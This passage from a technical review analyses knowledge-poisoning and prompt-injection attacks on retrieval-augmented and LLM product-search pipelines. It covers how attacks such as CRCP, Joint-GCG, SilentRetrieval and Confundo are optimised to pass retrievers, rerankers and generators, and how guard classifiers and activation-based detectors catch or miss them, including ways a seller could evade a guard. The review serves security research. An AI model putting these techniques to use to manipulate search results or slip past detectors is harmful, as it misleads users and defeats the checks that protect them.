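| STS | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 13.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Average | 21.9% | 30.0% | 22.7% | 39.1% | 32.8% | 33.1% |

For products in sixth place, the average success rate was about the same in the full pipeline as with the fixed list, but both CORE attacks did better in the full pipeline. With the dense retriever, CORE-reason rose from 55.0% to 75.5%, too large a difference to be chance over 200 queries. Products in sixth place survived retrieval 88.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.9% for those in tenth place.

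For products in tenth place, the generator-only test also greatly overestimated TAP and underestimated CORE-reason by 23 percentage points. CORE-reason does better in the full pipeline because the reranker moves its products up and removes half of their competitors before the generator chooses. A researcher who tested only the generator would have picked TAP as the most dangerous attack by a wide margin, although both CORE attacks beat it in the full pipeline.

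Jin and colleagues reported that their best strategy moved a last-place product into the top three 86.6% of the time, and into first place 80.3% of the time, on average over four commercial models. Yin and colleagues measured 53.5% for CORE-reason end to end. Most of the difference must come from something other than retrieval and reranking, such as the models, because the rate was only 30.5% when Yin and colleagues tested the generator alone on a last-place product. Jin and colleagues generally had the model under attack write the text as well, and those models were much more capable than Qwen3-8B.

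So adding the missing stages lowers attack success rates for text that has little to do with the query, but can raise them for text that matches it.

### Multiplying the stage rates

If one group had measured only retrieval survival and another only how often the reranker puts the edited product in the top five of a fixed list, multiplying the two rates would predict the result for the full pipeline. The predictions in the table below aren't in the paper but follow from its figures for products in tenth place. The text after the table explains the possible range.

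| Attack | Retriever | Predicted share in top five | Possible range | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | BM25 | 32.8% | 15.5–50.5% | 15.5% |
| Instruction override | dense | 50.0% | 41.5–68.0% | 25.5% |
| CORE-review | BM25 | 56.4% | 52.5–63.0% | 61.0% |
| CORE-review | dense | 64.6% | 63.0–68.0% | 61.5% |
| CORE-reason | BM25 | 54.6% | 51.0–60.0% | 62.5% |
| CORE-reason | dense | 64.0% | 63.5–65.0% | 72.5% |
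| TAP | BM25 | 53.3% | 49.0–59.5% | 40.5% |
| TAP | dense | 52.6% | 47.5–60.5% | 45.5% |

For the instruction override with BM25, the product is 50.5% × 65.0% = 32.8%, more than twice the observed 15.5%. For CORE-reason with the dense retriever, the product is 98.5% × 65.0% = 64.0%, which is below the observed rate. The errors for CORE-review are small.

Dependence between the stages can't by itself explain most of these results. It would require a negative covariance between stages for the override and a positive one for CORE-reason.

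For the override with the dense retriever, 136 of the 200 edited products got past the retriever, and the reranker put 147 in the top five in the fixed test. If the reranker treated each product the same way in both tests, at least 136 + 147 − 200 = 83 products would pass both stages, but only 51 did. Under the same assumption, at most 130 products could pass both stages for CORE-reason with the dense retriever, because only 130 reached the top five in the fixed test, but 145 passed both. The "possible range" column gives these limits for each case. Six of the eight observed rates lie outside them, and a seventh, for the override with BM25, is exactly at the lower limit.

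The reranker must therefore have treated some of the same descriptions differently in the two tests. In the fixed test, the edited product was always tenth in the reranker's input, but in the full pipeline the retriever determined its position, and the other nine products could differ too. Random sampling of words doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers had the model always choose its most probable next word.

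This is a more basic problem than covariance. The covariance formula corrects for the mix of descriptions that reach the second stage, but it assumes that each description has the same chance of passing that stage whether it arrives from the first stage or directly. For a listwise reranker, that chance depends on what else the retriever returns and in which order. Two groups that measured their stages separately therefore couldn't fix the prediction by calculating the covariance between their results, and would have to run the stages together.

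### The reranker and the generator favour different positions

To measure the effect of position, Yin and colleagues swapped the attacked product between sixth and tenth place in the fixed list of ten, leaving the other eight products where they were. They gave each version of the list to the reranker and, separately, to the generator. These are the results for the products originally in tenth place, averaged over both retrievers.

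| Attack | Reranker's top three, listed sixth | Reranker's top three, listed tenth | Generator recommends, listed sixth | Generator recommends, listed tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 31.2% | 66.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| CORE-review | 43.5% | 61.5% | 40.2% | 30.2% |
| CORE-reason | 42.8% | 58.8% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| TAP | 40.0% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 77.5% |

The reranker ranked these products higher when they came last in its input, while the generator recommended them more often when they came earlier. The gradient attacks showed the same tendency, but their rates at the reranker were very low, and the rate for SRP was 2.8% in both positions. Yin and colleagues connect the reranker's result to the known tendency of language models to overlook the middle of a long input, and the generator's to a tendency of recommendation models to favour the first item listed. The experiment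 had no unedited products for comparison, so these position effects may apply to products in general and not just to attacked ones.

The two preferences can help the attacker when the reranker and generator run in sequence. A product that barely gets past the retriever appears last in the reranker's input, where the reranker is most likely to promote it. If it then appears first in the generator's input, it is again in a good position.

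Position might also explain why the override performed so badly in the full pipeline. It depended more on position than any other attack, and it was always in the better of the two positions in the fixed test. In the full pipeline, the products that still reached the reranker despite the damage to their descriptions were probably those the retriever had originally ranked high. They could drop several places and still enter the reranker's input in the middle, where the override worked less than half as often.

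The gains of CORE-reason are harder to explain this way. The retriever moves CORE-reason's products towards the front, and the swap test suggests that this would hurt them at the reranker, but that test compared only sixth and tenth place. If the reranker mainly overlooks the middle of its input, second place could be as good as tenth. This is a guess, because the paper has no measurements for the first few positions.

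### How far the retriever's list reaches

The main text says the reranker receives ten products, but an appendix says it orders the retriever's first 40 and the researchers keep the best ten. If the reranker receives 40, an edited description that fell to fifteenth place in the retriever's ranking would still reach it and could move back up.

The reranker almost certainly received ten products, not 40, in the reported results. The paper's step-by-step procedure counts an attempt as failed as soon as the product leaves the retriever's first ten. According to the same appendix, reranking also didn't change how many relevant products were among the first ten. This is what happens if the reranker only reorders the same ten products, whereas choosing ten from 40 would nearly always change the number.

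The losses at retrieval were therefore measured with a short candidate list. Many systems give their reranker more candidates; Anthropic's tests, for example, used 150. With a longer list, fewer products with an instruction override would drop out before the reranker could read the instruction. The attack might then do considerably better than 12.0% to 17.5%, although the attacked product would also compete with many more candidates. Yin and colleagues didn't test a longer list.

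### What else limits the results

Before the attack, the retriever had already placed every target among the ten products the reranker saw. The results therefore show how well a moderately successful product keeps or improves its position. The study doesn't test whether any of these attacks could get a blender that usually ranks two-hundredth into the top ten. It also doesn't test adding new documents, the usual method in knowledge poisoning.

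The sample also contains more poor matches than a normal search would return. For the products in tenth place, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of the four relevance labels, though complements make up only about 5% of the labelled products in the collection. This helps test whether an attack can promote irrelevant products. Both CORE attacks promoted irrelevant products about as well as relevant ones, while TAP did markedly worse with irrelevant ones.

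Using one model family for everything makes the results hard to generalise. Qwen3-8B was the reranker, the generator, the model that wrote the CORE texts and the model the gradient attacks had access to. An attacker rarely has the target's exact model, so the results may overstate attack success, but a stronger writing model might produce more persuasive text. The researchers used one model because a different reranker would place different products sixth and tenth, making the attack rates hard to compare.

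The study also covers only one domain, product search, and its pipeline used only the products' titles and bullet points. A real shop can also use ratings, sales and brand reputation, which a seller can't change by editing a description. Yin and colleagues expect that this information would make the attacks less effective.

None of the seven attacks was optimised for the whole pipeline. The instruction override is the same passage every time. In the other six, the attacker revised the text or string according to how a language model responded to a fixed list, without measuring retrieval. The success rates are therefore those of existing attacks reused unchanged, and an attacker who knows about the retriever could presumably do better.

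*SAGEO Arena* (2026) offers some independent support for testing all stages together. It provides a full search pipeline for studying how website owners can legitimately make their pages more visible in generated answers. It too found that results from simpler benchmarks don't readily carry over to the full pipeline, and that optimising for each stage helps.

### Tests on newer models

Qwen3-8B dates from 2025 and is far less capable than the models that large companies use in late 2026. Several groups have tested related attacks on newer models, but each left out part of the pipeline.

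Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. For each query, they took ten web documents and rewrote one with seven methods for making text more attractive to language models. The rewriting kept the facts and added no instructions, so the attack is neither knowledge poisoning nor ordinary prompt injection. A small reranking model chose five of the ten documents, and a larger model wrote the answer. Without a special defence, GPT-5.5 used the rewritten document as a source in 45.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 52.9%.

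These rates look similar to those of the CORE attacks, but they measure something easier, because the answer only had to use the document as a source, whereas in the shop it had to recommend a product. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the models used the same document before it was rewritten, so it isn't clear how much the attack added. Because the ten documents were fixed, the rewriting couldn't cause a document to drop out at retrieval.

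Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on requests for ranked recommendations, such as hotels. They saved the web pages the models had found, edited one page up to 20 times and gave the whole set back to the models in the same order. The business they were trying to promote reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Plain claims about rankings and ready-made lists generally worked better than instructions. They state that they didn't test whether an edited page would survive retrieval and reranking.

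Attack success depends heavily on the model. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put false pages at the top of the search results of 13 models and checked whether the answer recommended the attacker's product or service. The attack succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time on average, while a set of false sources that cited each other succeeded 37.2% of the time.

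In this test, the more capable models were often safer. GPT-5.4 mini had a rate of 0.8%, compared with 6.4% for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 12.5%, compared with 0% for the larger Sonnet. Qian and colleagues found the opposite for rerankers in 2025. The two results don't contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues tested models that write answers and used different attacks. But they make it risky to assume that a 2026 reranker would obey planted instructions as readily as GPT-4.1 mini did.

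Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pages would reach the top of the search results. None of the three studies edited a document, then searched the whole collection again and followed that document through to the answer. It is therefore still unknown how often these attacks would succeed in a complete pipeline built on late-2026 models.

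## Attacks rebuilt to pass every stage

None of the attacks in the shop test took the retriever into account. Nie and colleagues (June 2026) designed a knowledge-poisoning attack, CRCP, for a pipeline that cuts documents into chunks, retrieves the best chunks, reranks them and gives a few to the generator. In their tests, older attacks lost most of their success in this pipeline, while CRCP lost almost none.

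In *Joint-GCG*, one of the older attacks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already optimised each document against the retriever and the generator together, but they didn't test the attack with a reranker.

### How much of a match survives chunking

An attacker may check how well a whole document matches the question, but the retriever compares the question with chunks. Nie and colleagues measure the difference with the signal retention rate:

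highest score of any chunk / score of the whole document,

where each score is the retriever's similarity to the question.

Suppose the seller's whole page scores 0.80 for "quiet blender", and its four chunks score 0.28, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16. The rate is 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35. If the seller rewrites the page so that every paragraph names the blender and calls it quiet, the best chunk might score 0.68, for a rate of 0.85. According to Nie and colleagues, rerankers reliably keep a chunk only if the rate is at least 0.70.

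With 128-character chunks, the median rate was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.30 for Joint-GCG, and every document from both attacks was below 0.70. CRCP had a median of 0.81, and 7% of its documents were below 0.70. With 512-character chunks, the medians for the older attacks were about 0.7.

The rate is a poor indicator of whether a chunk will outrank its competitors, since a page that hardly matches the question can still have a rate of 1. The rate can exceed 1 if a page has one relevant paragraph surrounded by filler.

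The low figure for PoisonedRAG is also hard to explain, because its documents contain a copy of the question. Most questions fit into 128 characters, so one chunk should still match the question closely unless a cut falls inside it. A 128-character chunk holds only about 20 words, far less than the few hundred tokens developers often allow.

### The four-part objective

CRCP starts with a passage in which a language model presents the false answer as fact. A search then replaces individual tokens to increase

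1.0 × retrieval + 2.0 × reranking + 0.5 × coherence − 0.3 × boundary.

- Retrieval is the similarity between the question and the attacker's chunks, averaged over several ways of cutting the document.
- Reranking is the score that a surrogate reranker gives a chunk for the question.
- Coherence is the average similarity between the question and each word of the chunk, read in context.
- Boundary is how much the retrieval score changes when the cuts move by a random distance.

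Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four terms are, in order, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 for one draft and 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. Their totals are 1.53 and 2.37. The search would select the second draft despite its slightly worse retrieval, because it does much better at reranking and depends less on where the cuts fall.

CRCP's objective has no term for the generator, so the attack depends on the first draft stating the false answer clearly enough and on the token replacements preserving it. CRCP jointly targets the retriever and the reranker, whereas Joint-GCG jointly targets the retriever and the generator.

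### What chunking and reranking did to older attacks

The table shows success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator. The RAG Paradox is another knowledge-poisoning attack.

| Attack | Retriever and generator only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| CRCP | 92.81% | 92.19% |

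The pattern was the same for five other generators and two other collections. In the full pipeline, the older attacks succeeded 12% to 37% of the time, while CRCP succeeded 89% to 96% of the time.

The comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't show the separate effect of each. Nie and colleagues also don't give the chunk size. In a separate test, CRCP succeeded 88% to 94% of the time with chunks of 512 characters and 80% to 86% with chunks of 128. The success rate fell further, to between 70% and 77%, when the software embedded the whole document before cutting it, so that each small chunk's embedding also reflected the surrounding text.

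CRCP's 92.19% therefore suggests that the main comparison used the larger chunks. But at that size, the older attacks had a median retention rate of about 0.7, which is the threshold, so around half of their documents should have kept enough of the match. Fragmentation alone would not explain why PoisonedRAG fell to 13%.

There are also reasons to question the starting rates. Without chunking and reranking, 32.60% of GPT-4o's answers under PoisonedRAG contained the correct answer and 88.20% matched the attacker's answer, so at least a fifth counted as both. For Joint-GCG, the 94.33% in the table is much higher than the success rates Wang and colleagues had reported, which were at most 57% on generators they hadn't optimised against. On GPT-4o, their optimisation raised success by only 2%. A different set-up, such as more injected documents per question, could explain the discrepancy, but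 the discrepancy makes the size of the fall less certain.

### An ablation that contradicts the text

To find out which parts of the objective matter, Nie and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the full pipeline on Natural Questions.

| Objective | Success, GPT-4o | Success, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 92.19% | 93.09% |
| Without boundary | 61.3% | 62.7% |
| Without reranking | 55.8% | 56.1% |
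| Without coherence | 43.4% | 44.2% |
| Retrieval only | 14.2% | 15.3% |

According to the paper's text, the reranking term is the most important, but in the table, removing the coherence term causes a larger loss than removing the reranking term. The text also gives losses of 19 percentage points for removing coherence and 11 for removing boundary, while the table shows losses of about 49 and 31 with GPT-4o.

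A second table shows results for different weights. The paper states that success stays at 91.5% or more for any reranking weight between 1.0 and 3.0, but the table gives 71.2% for a weight of 1.0 with GPT-4o. It also gives 45.3% for a weight of 0.5, which seems odd because success was 55.8% without the reranking term.

The importance of coherence is also surprising because many retrievers compute a chunk's embedding by averaging the embeddings of its words, as the paper describes for one of its two chunking methods. In that case, the coherence term (the average similarity of the words to the question) nearly equals the retrieval term (the similarity of the chunk to the question), so removing it shouldn't cut success by half.

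These conflicts make it impossible to rank the three added terms by importance. An attack optimised only for retrieval mostly failed in both the ablation and the main comparison, but both come from the same paper, so this broader result needs support from other experiments.

### A much smaller loss from reranking

Qian (2026) found in *SilentRetrieval* that reranking weakened a different attack much less. SilentRetrieval injects one document per question. The attacker takes the genuine passage that ranks first for the question, adjusts its length to about 100 tokens, and runs a gradient search that changes up to three words at a time while keeping the text fluent. A language model then adds a sentence in the same style that gives the false answer.

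The main test used 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and 361,000 passages. GPT-4 judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim, which is stricter than checking whether it contains the claim. The reranker was a small cross-encoder with 22 million parameters.

| Pipeline | Document in top five | Document in top ten | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
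| Dense retriever and reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Dense and keyword retriever | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Dense and keyword retriever and reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

Reranking lowered the share of documents in the top ten by 11.4 percentage points, whereas the older attacks' success rates fell by 62 to 75 points in the tests by Nie and colleagues.

The reranker reduced the attack's success almost entirely by keeping its documents away from the generator. This assumes that the generator reads the top five documents, as in Qian's standard setting, and that the attack works only when its document is among them. Without the reranker, the attack then succeeded in 57.5 / 76.8 = 75% of the cases where its document reached the generator. With the reranker, the rate was 46.8 / 62.4 = 75%, and in the two pipelines with keyword search it was 76% to 77%. Because the documents that got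 through were about as persuasive as before, multiplying the separate rates would have worked well here, unlike in the shop test.

### Adding the reranker to the search

Qian then tested an adaptive attack, which adds the cross-encoder's score to the search objective. Against the dense retriever and reranker, the share of documents in the top ten rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, and success rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. The adaptive attack thus recovered about half of the top-ten share lost to the reranker and about two fifths of the lost success. Writing one document took 42 minutes, up from 15.

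When keyword search was also added, the attack had to do well on three scores at once. Rebuilding it to do so raised its success rate only from 41.5% to 44.1%, recovering a sixth of the loss relative to the plain dense retriever, and took 51 minutes per document.

In these tests, the attacker and defender used cross-encoders from the same family. Larger rerankers reduced the share of original SilentRetrieval documents in the top ten to 68–69%, but Qian didn't run the adaptive attack against them.

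### Why the two studies differ

Nie et al. and Qian never tested the same attack with the same reranker, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Qian re-tested PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG only without reranking, where they succeeded 48.2% and 62.8% of the time, respectively, with one document per question.

Chunking is one likely reason for the difference. SilentRetrieval's documents are about as long as the passages in the collection and aren't split into chunks, whereas chunking may have caused some of the damage that Nie and colleagues measured.

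The starting text probably matters too. Most of a SilentRetrieval document is a lightly altered copy of the passage that best matches the question, so a reranker is likely to rank it highly, as in Tamber and Lin's experiment with inserted sentences.

The reranker's size explains less. One of Qian's larger rerankers was a version of MonoT5, which Nie and colleagues also used, and it still left 68.4% of the documents in the top ten.

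SilentRetrieval also has an unexplained result. When Qian added the false sentence to the original passage without the gradient search, only 38.2% of the documents reached the top ten, compared with 84.6% after the search. The search doesn't take the false sentence as input, so it isn't clear how it could prepare the passage for that sentence. The passages it produced also reached the top ten only 84.6% of the time before any sentence was added, although each had started as the top result. Qian suggests that the search trades some rank for robustness, but nothing in its objective rewards that trade.

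### When half of the text still works

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, provide independent evidence that chunking weakens older attacks, including PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG. They put each short attack text inside a longer document, cut the document into 128-token chunks and gave the generator the best three. With Llama 3 8B, their own attack, Confundo, succeeded for 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the strongest older attack they tested.

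Confundo is a small language model trained to write attack texts. Its training rewards texts that match the question, lead a surrogate generator to the false answer, work for reworded questions and read fluently. To prepare for chunking, the training software cuts each text at a random point, scores the two pieces separately and uses the better score. A text that repeats the essentials on both sides of the cut would therefore score better than one that puts a product's name in one half and the false claim about it in the other.

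When Hu and colleagues removed the training on cuts and reworded questions, the retriever still returned 91% of the texts, down from 100%, but the attack's success rate fell to 62% with one generator and 59% with another. Most of the loss therefore occurred after retrieval, probably because the generator often received a chunk that was on the right subject but no longer made the false claim convincingly. Nie and colleagues' retention rate would not reflect this loss, because it measures only how well the best chunk matches the question, not whether it contains the attacker's answer.

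With a reranker, Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time and AuthChain 55%. Hu and colleagues say reranking had little effect because the order of the texts hardly changes the answer. This suggests their reranker mainly reordered texts the generator would have read anyway. If so, the test is weak evidence that Confundo would survive a reranker that discards most candidates.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports, as Nie and colleagues did, that reranking can greatly weaken earlier attacks but that attackers can recover from the loss. Its attack writes a convincing false document, then makes very small changes to help it pass the reranker while staying readable. This was more effective than existing attacks across several collections, language models and rerankers, and could work with a single injected document.

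### An attacker who can see every stage

An attacker with copies of the models can tell which stage is about to reject a document and concentrate on that one. Joint-GCG does this automatically. It minimises

(1 − α) × generation loss + α × retrieval loss,

and counts the generation loss only if the retriever returns the document. The generation loss is low when the generator is likely to give the attacker's answer, and the retrieval loss is low when the document matches the question.

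The weight α depends on the document's lead over the best genuine document, divided by the average gap between neighbouring documents in the results. If this ratio is P, then

α = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−P)).

If the two documents are tied, P is 0 and both losses count equally. If the attacker's document is behind by two average gaps, α is 0.88 and the search works mostly on retrieval. If it is ahead by the same distance, α is 0.12 and the search works mostly on the generator.

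Joint optimisation helped most where attacks on the generator alone more often failed to get past the retriever. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B and the Contriever retriever, a string optimised only for the generator left 72% of the documents retrievable, and the attack succeeded 72% of the time. Joint-GCG raised these rates to 99% and 92%. With the BGE retriever, 96% of the documents were retrievable even without joint optimisation, and both attacks succeeded 93% of the time.

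To calculate P, the attacker also has to know which other documents the retriever returns. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who used an invented collection instead. On MS MARCO, again with Contriever and Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 94% to 62%. Unoptimised text succeeded 51% of the time, so about three quarters of the gain from optimisation depended on seeing the real competing documents.

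Real systems may reveal some of this information. Wang and colleagues point out that many of them cite their sources, and Sui, Yuan and colleagues argue in *CtrlRAG* that displaying retrieved texts gives outsiders a new way to attack.

### An attacker who sees only the answer

*RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can query the target but knows nothing about its components. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack documents, with a reward that depends partly on whether the target gives the attacker's answer. The attack's success rate was up to 72 percentage points higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

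This feedback doesn't show which stage caused a failure. In an earlier example, the seller made 1,000 attempts, of which 60 ended in a recommendation. Of the 940 failures, 400 happened at the retriever, 360 at the reranker and 180 at the generator. The seller sees a reply without the blender in all 940 cases, so they can't tell whether to mention quietness more often or to argue more persuasively.

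Improvements are also hard to notice. Suppose a new edit raises the retriever's pass rate from 60% to 90% and leaves the later stages' conditional pass rates at 40% and 25%. End-to-end success then rises from 6% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the seller would need about 1,200 trials of each version. A seller who could see the retriever's results would need only about 30 of each.

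The feedback can also hide a useful change. If the same edit lowered the generator's conditional pass rate from 25% to about 17%, end-to-end success would stay at 6%, and the seller would probably discard the edit even though it improved retrieval.

If the answer listed its sources, the seller could tell whether the description had reached the generator. If it hadn't, the seller still couldn't tell whether it had failed at the retriever or the reranker.

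Attackers can partly make up for missing feedback by scoring documents themselves, though these scores are only guesses about how the target's stages will respond. RIPRAG also rewards similarity to the question, which gives the training a signal about relevance even when the target's answer doesn't change. *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses separate rewards for relevance, influence on the generator and natural wording.

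### Access, cost and the comparison with biometrics

The attacks differ greatly in what they require.

| Attack | Models the attacker uses | What the attacker sees of the target | Reranker in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-GCG | Full copies of the retriever and generator | Top results for the question | No |
| CRCP | Surrogates of the same type as the target's models | Nothing, or the reranker's scores | Yes |
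| SilentRetrieval | Full copy of the retriever | Top passage for the question | Only in the adaptive version |
| Confundo | Small surrogates | Nothing | No |
| RIPRAG | A language model that writes the documents | Answers to many queries | Only through its effect on the answer |

In the voice and face experiments, joint attacks did best when the attacker had good copies of every stage. SilentRetrieval likewise did worse when Qian built its documents on one retriever and tested them on five others. The share of documents in the top ten fell from 84.6% to an average of 64.7%, and the success rate fell from 57.5% to 39.3%.

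Confundo fits it less well. Its surrogate generator had only 0.6 billion parameters, but its attacks succeeded 86% to 92% of the time across several target generators, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also did well with retrievers not used in its training. A plainly worded false claim that closely matches the question may not need much tuning to a particular model, while a small change to a sound wave usually does.

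The attacks also differ in how much computing time they need. The adaptive version of SilentRetrieval takes 42 minutes per document, so covering 1,000 questions would take 700 hours, or about a month on one machine. Confundo requires a training run, but the trained model can then write texts for new questions. On a set of questions about news articles, it succeeded 83% of the time for questions used in training and 74% of the time for others.

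The evidence supports the main finding from biometrics, that an attack is more likely to get past a stage if its objective includes that stage. It is less clear how much this helps. CRCP recovered nearly everything, but its paper reports conflicting figures. SilentRetrieval recovered about half, against a small reranker that the attacker had copied.

It is also uncertain whether this would work in the shop. Nie and colleagues, Qian, and Hu and colleagues all used rerankers that score each text separately. A listwise reranker would be harder to include in the objective, because its ranking of the seller's blender also depends on the other nine descriptions and their order. But persuasion or instructions, which these attacks didn't use, might work on it.

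The seller also has to cover many questions and wordings. When Qian optimised one SilentRetrieval document for two related questions, it reached the top ten 76.3% of the time, but only 58.4% when optimised for five. About a third of the attack's successes disappeared when the user rephrased the question. Confundo lost only 7% of its success on reworded questions because its training had included paraphrases, but the seller's customers will also ask different questions.

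## Detectors placed between retrieval and generation

The shop could also put a detector in front of the generator to look for signs of an attack. The seller would then face much the same problem as the attackers who had to fool an image classifier and its detector with a single image.

### Classifiers that read the text

The simplest detector is a text classifier that outputs the probability that a document is an attack. The software removes the document if this probability is above a threshold. The classifier can be much smaller than the generator because it doesn't have to answer the customer's question.

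Yin and colleagues tested three off-the-shelf guard classifiers on the seven attacks from their shopping pipeline: Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, and the Qwen developers' Qwen3Guard. They also fine-tuned Prompt Guard on attacked and clean product descriptions from 104 queries.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the guard flags) and is high only if both are high. In the balanced test, half of the documents were attacks, and each attacked description was paired with the product's original description. In the pipeline test, the guard received the ten products from each search, at most one of which was attacked.

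| Attack | Llama Guard, balanced | Qwen3Guard, balanced | Prompt Guard, balanced | Fine-tuned, balanced | Fine-tuned, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 79.2 |
| CORE-review | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 | 84.4 |
| CORE-reason | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 85.2 |
| TAP | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 78.9 |
| SRP | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 | 82.6 |
| RAF | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 | 76.2 |
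| STS | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 | 82.1 |

The off-the-shelf guards missed nearly all the texts from CORE-review and CORE-reason, the two most successful attacks in the full pipeline. Judging from its scores, Llama Guard flagged about 6.5% of these texts, slightly less than the rate of about 8.4% for clean descriptions.

Prompt Guard detected the instruction override, which gives the model explicit orders, but not the CORE texts, which resemble buying advice. This difference can't fully explain the results, because TAP's texts may also contain explicit orders and Prompt Guard detected none of them.

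The fine-tuned guard averaged 96.9% on balanced data and 81.2% in the pipeline test. Judging from its balanced scores, it missed about 6% of the TAP texts and 15% of the RAF texts, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that it detects every attack is true of every type of attack but not of every document.

The training and test sets also both contained all seven attacks, though their queries differed. The results therefore show that the guard recognises known attacks on new products, but not how well it would recognise an eighth attack. The off-the-shelf version of the same guard did very well on one attack and caught none of another, so good results on these seven may not extend to others.

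The guard may also have learned superficial features. The CORE texts follow a template with similar headings, and every attack makes the description longer. A seller could remove the headings or shorten the description. Yin and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the guard, and they don't report how often the attacks would succeed end to end with the guard in place.

### When most documents are honest

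On balanced data, about 2.7% of the fine-tuned guard's alarms were false. This is its false discovery rate, and it depends on how common attacks are. If the guard flags a share t of attacks and a share f of clean documents, and there are n clean documents for every attack, then

false discovery rate = n × f / (n × f + t).

For n = 1, a false discovery rate of 2.7% means that f / t = 0.027 / 0.973 = 0.0277. If the guard's error rates stay the same, we can use this ratio to calculate the false discovery rate for any other mix.

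| Clean documents per attack | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 99 | 73% |
| 999 | 97% |

In the pipeline test, Yin and colleagues measured false discovery rates of 25.2% to 33.8%. They attribute the increase to the imbalance in the data, where about one document in ten was an attack, and not to more false alarms on clean products. The imbalance explains most of the increase, but at a ratio of 1:9 it alone would raise the rate to only 20%.

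Part of the difference arises because the real ratio was more uneven than 1:9. When an attacked product drops out at retrieval, the ten remaining products are presumably all clean. The survival rates in the full pipeline then imply about 9.5 clean products for every CORE-reason text and 14 for every instruction override. If the error rates were unchanged, the false discovery rates would be about 21% and 28%, below the measured 25.2% and 33.8%.

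The rest of the difference arises because the guard flagged about 3.6% of the clean products in this test, compared with 2.8% in the balanced one. Imbalance therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the increase.

Whether a 3.6% false positive rate is acceptable depends on how the shop responds to an alarm. If errors are independent, the guard would flag at least one of ten honest products in about 30% of searches. Leaving a good blender out of one reply does the customer little harm, but the shop couldn't reasonably ban sellers on this evidence, particularly if real attacks are much rarer than one in ten.

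### Signals from inside the reranker

A cross-encoder reranker's activations, the intermediate results it computes before producing a relevance score, may contain signs of an attack that the score doesn't show. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea, called CEG-RAG.

CEG-RAG uses multi-instance learning, a method for training on labelled groups. A label may indicate only that a set of retrieved chunks contains an attack, and the detector learns both to recognise such sets and to find the suspicious chunks in them. It replaces any suspicious chunks it finds with other chunks, so the generator still receives the same amount of text.

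On three question-answering collections, CEG-RAG recognised more than 85% of the poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of the poisoned chunks, with very few false alarms. It reduced the attack's success rate by 88.74% on average. These results are for knowledge poisoning, and the paper's abstract doesn't mention an attacker who knew about the detector. An attacker with a copy of the reranker could try to make the activations look normal, much as Qian's adaptive attack raised the reranker's score.

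Other internal signals can serve the same purpose. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) repeatedly makes small random changes to how the retriever processes a passage, for instance by hiding some of its words. Each time, it calculates how sensitive the passage's match with the question is to a small set of the retriever's parameters. If the results vary a lot, it moves the passage down the ranking.

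ProGRank is based on the idea that an optimised passage may owe its high score to a few fragile features that a random change can disrupt. The paper doesn't assume this of every attack, and it seems least likely for a fluent false claim that nobody has optimised for the retriever. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the method reduced the share of questions with an injected passage in the first 50 results to about 30%. The paper also reports that ProGRank withstood adaptive attacks better than an undefended retriever.

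### Taking a document away

An attack succeeds only if it changes the answer. *Through the Stealth Lens*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that a few poisoned passages can control the answer only if they influence the model more than the honest passages do, and that this makes them detectable. It estimates each passage's influence from attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each part of its input.

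Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, measure the influence more directly. Their filter has the generator answer the question once with all the retrieved documents and then once more without each of them. For every document, it calculates

(1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × fall in uncertainty,

where the second term is zero if removing the document makes the model less certain. The filter then removes the document with the highest score and generates the final answer from the rest.

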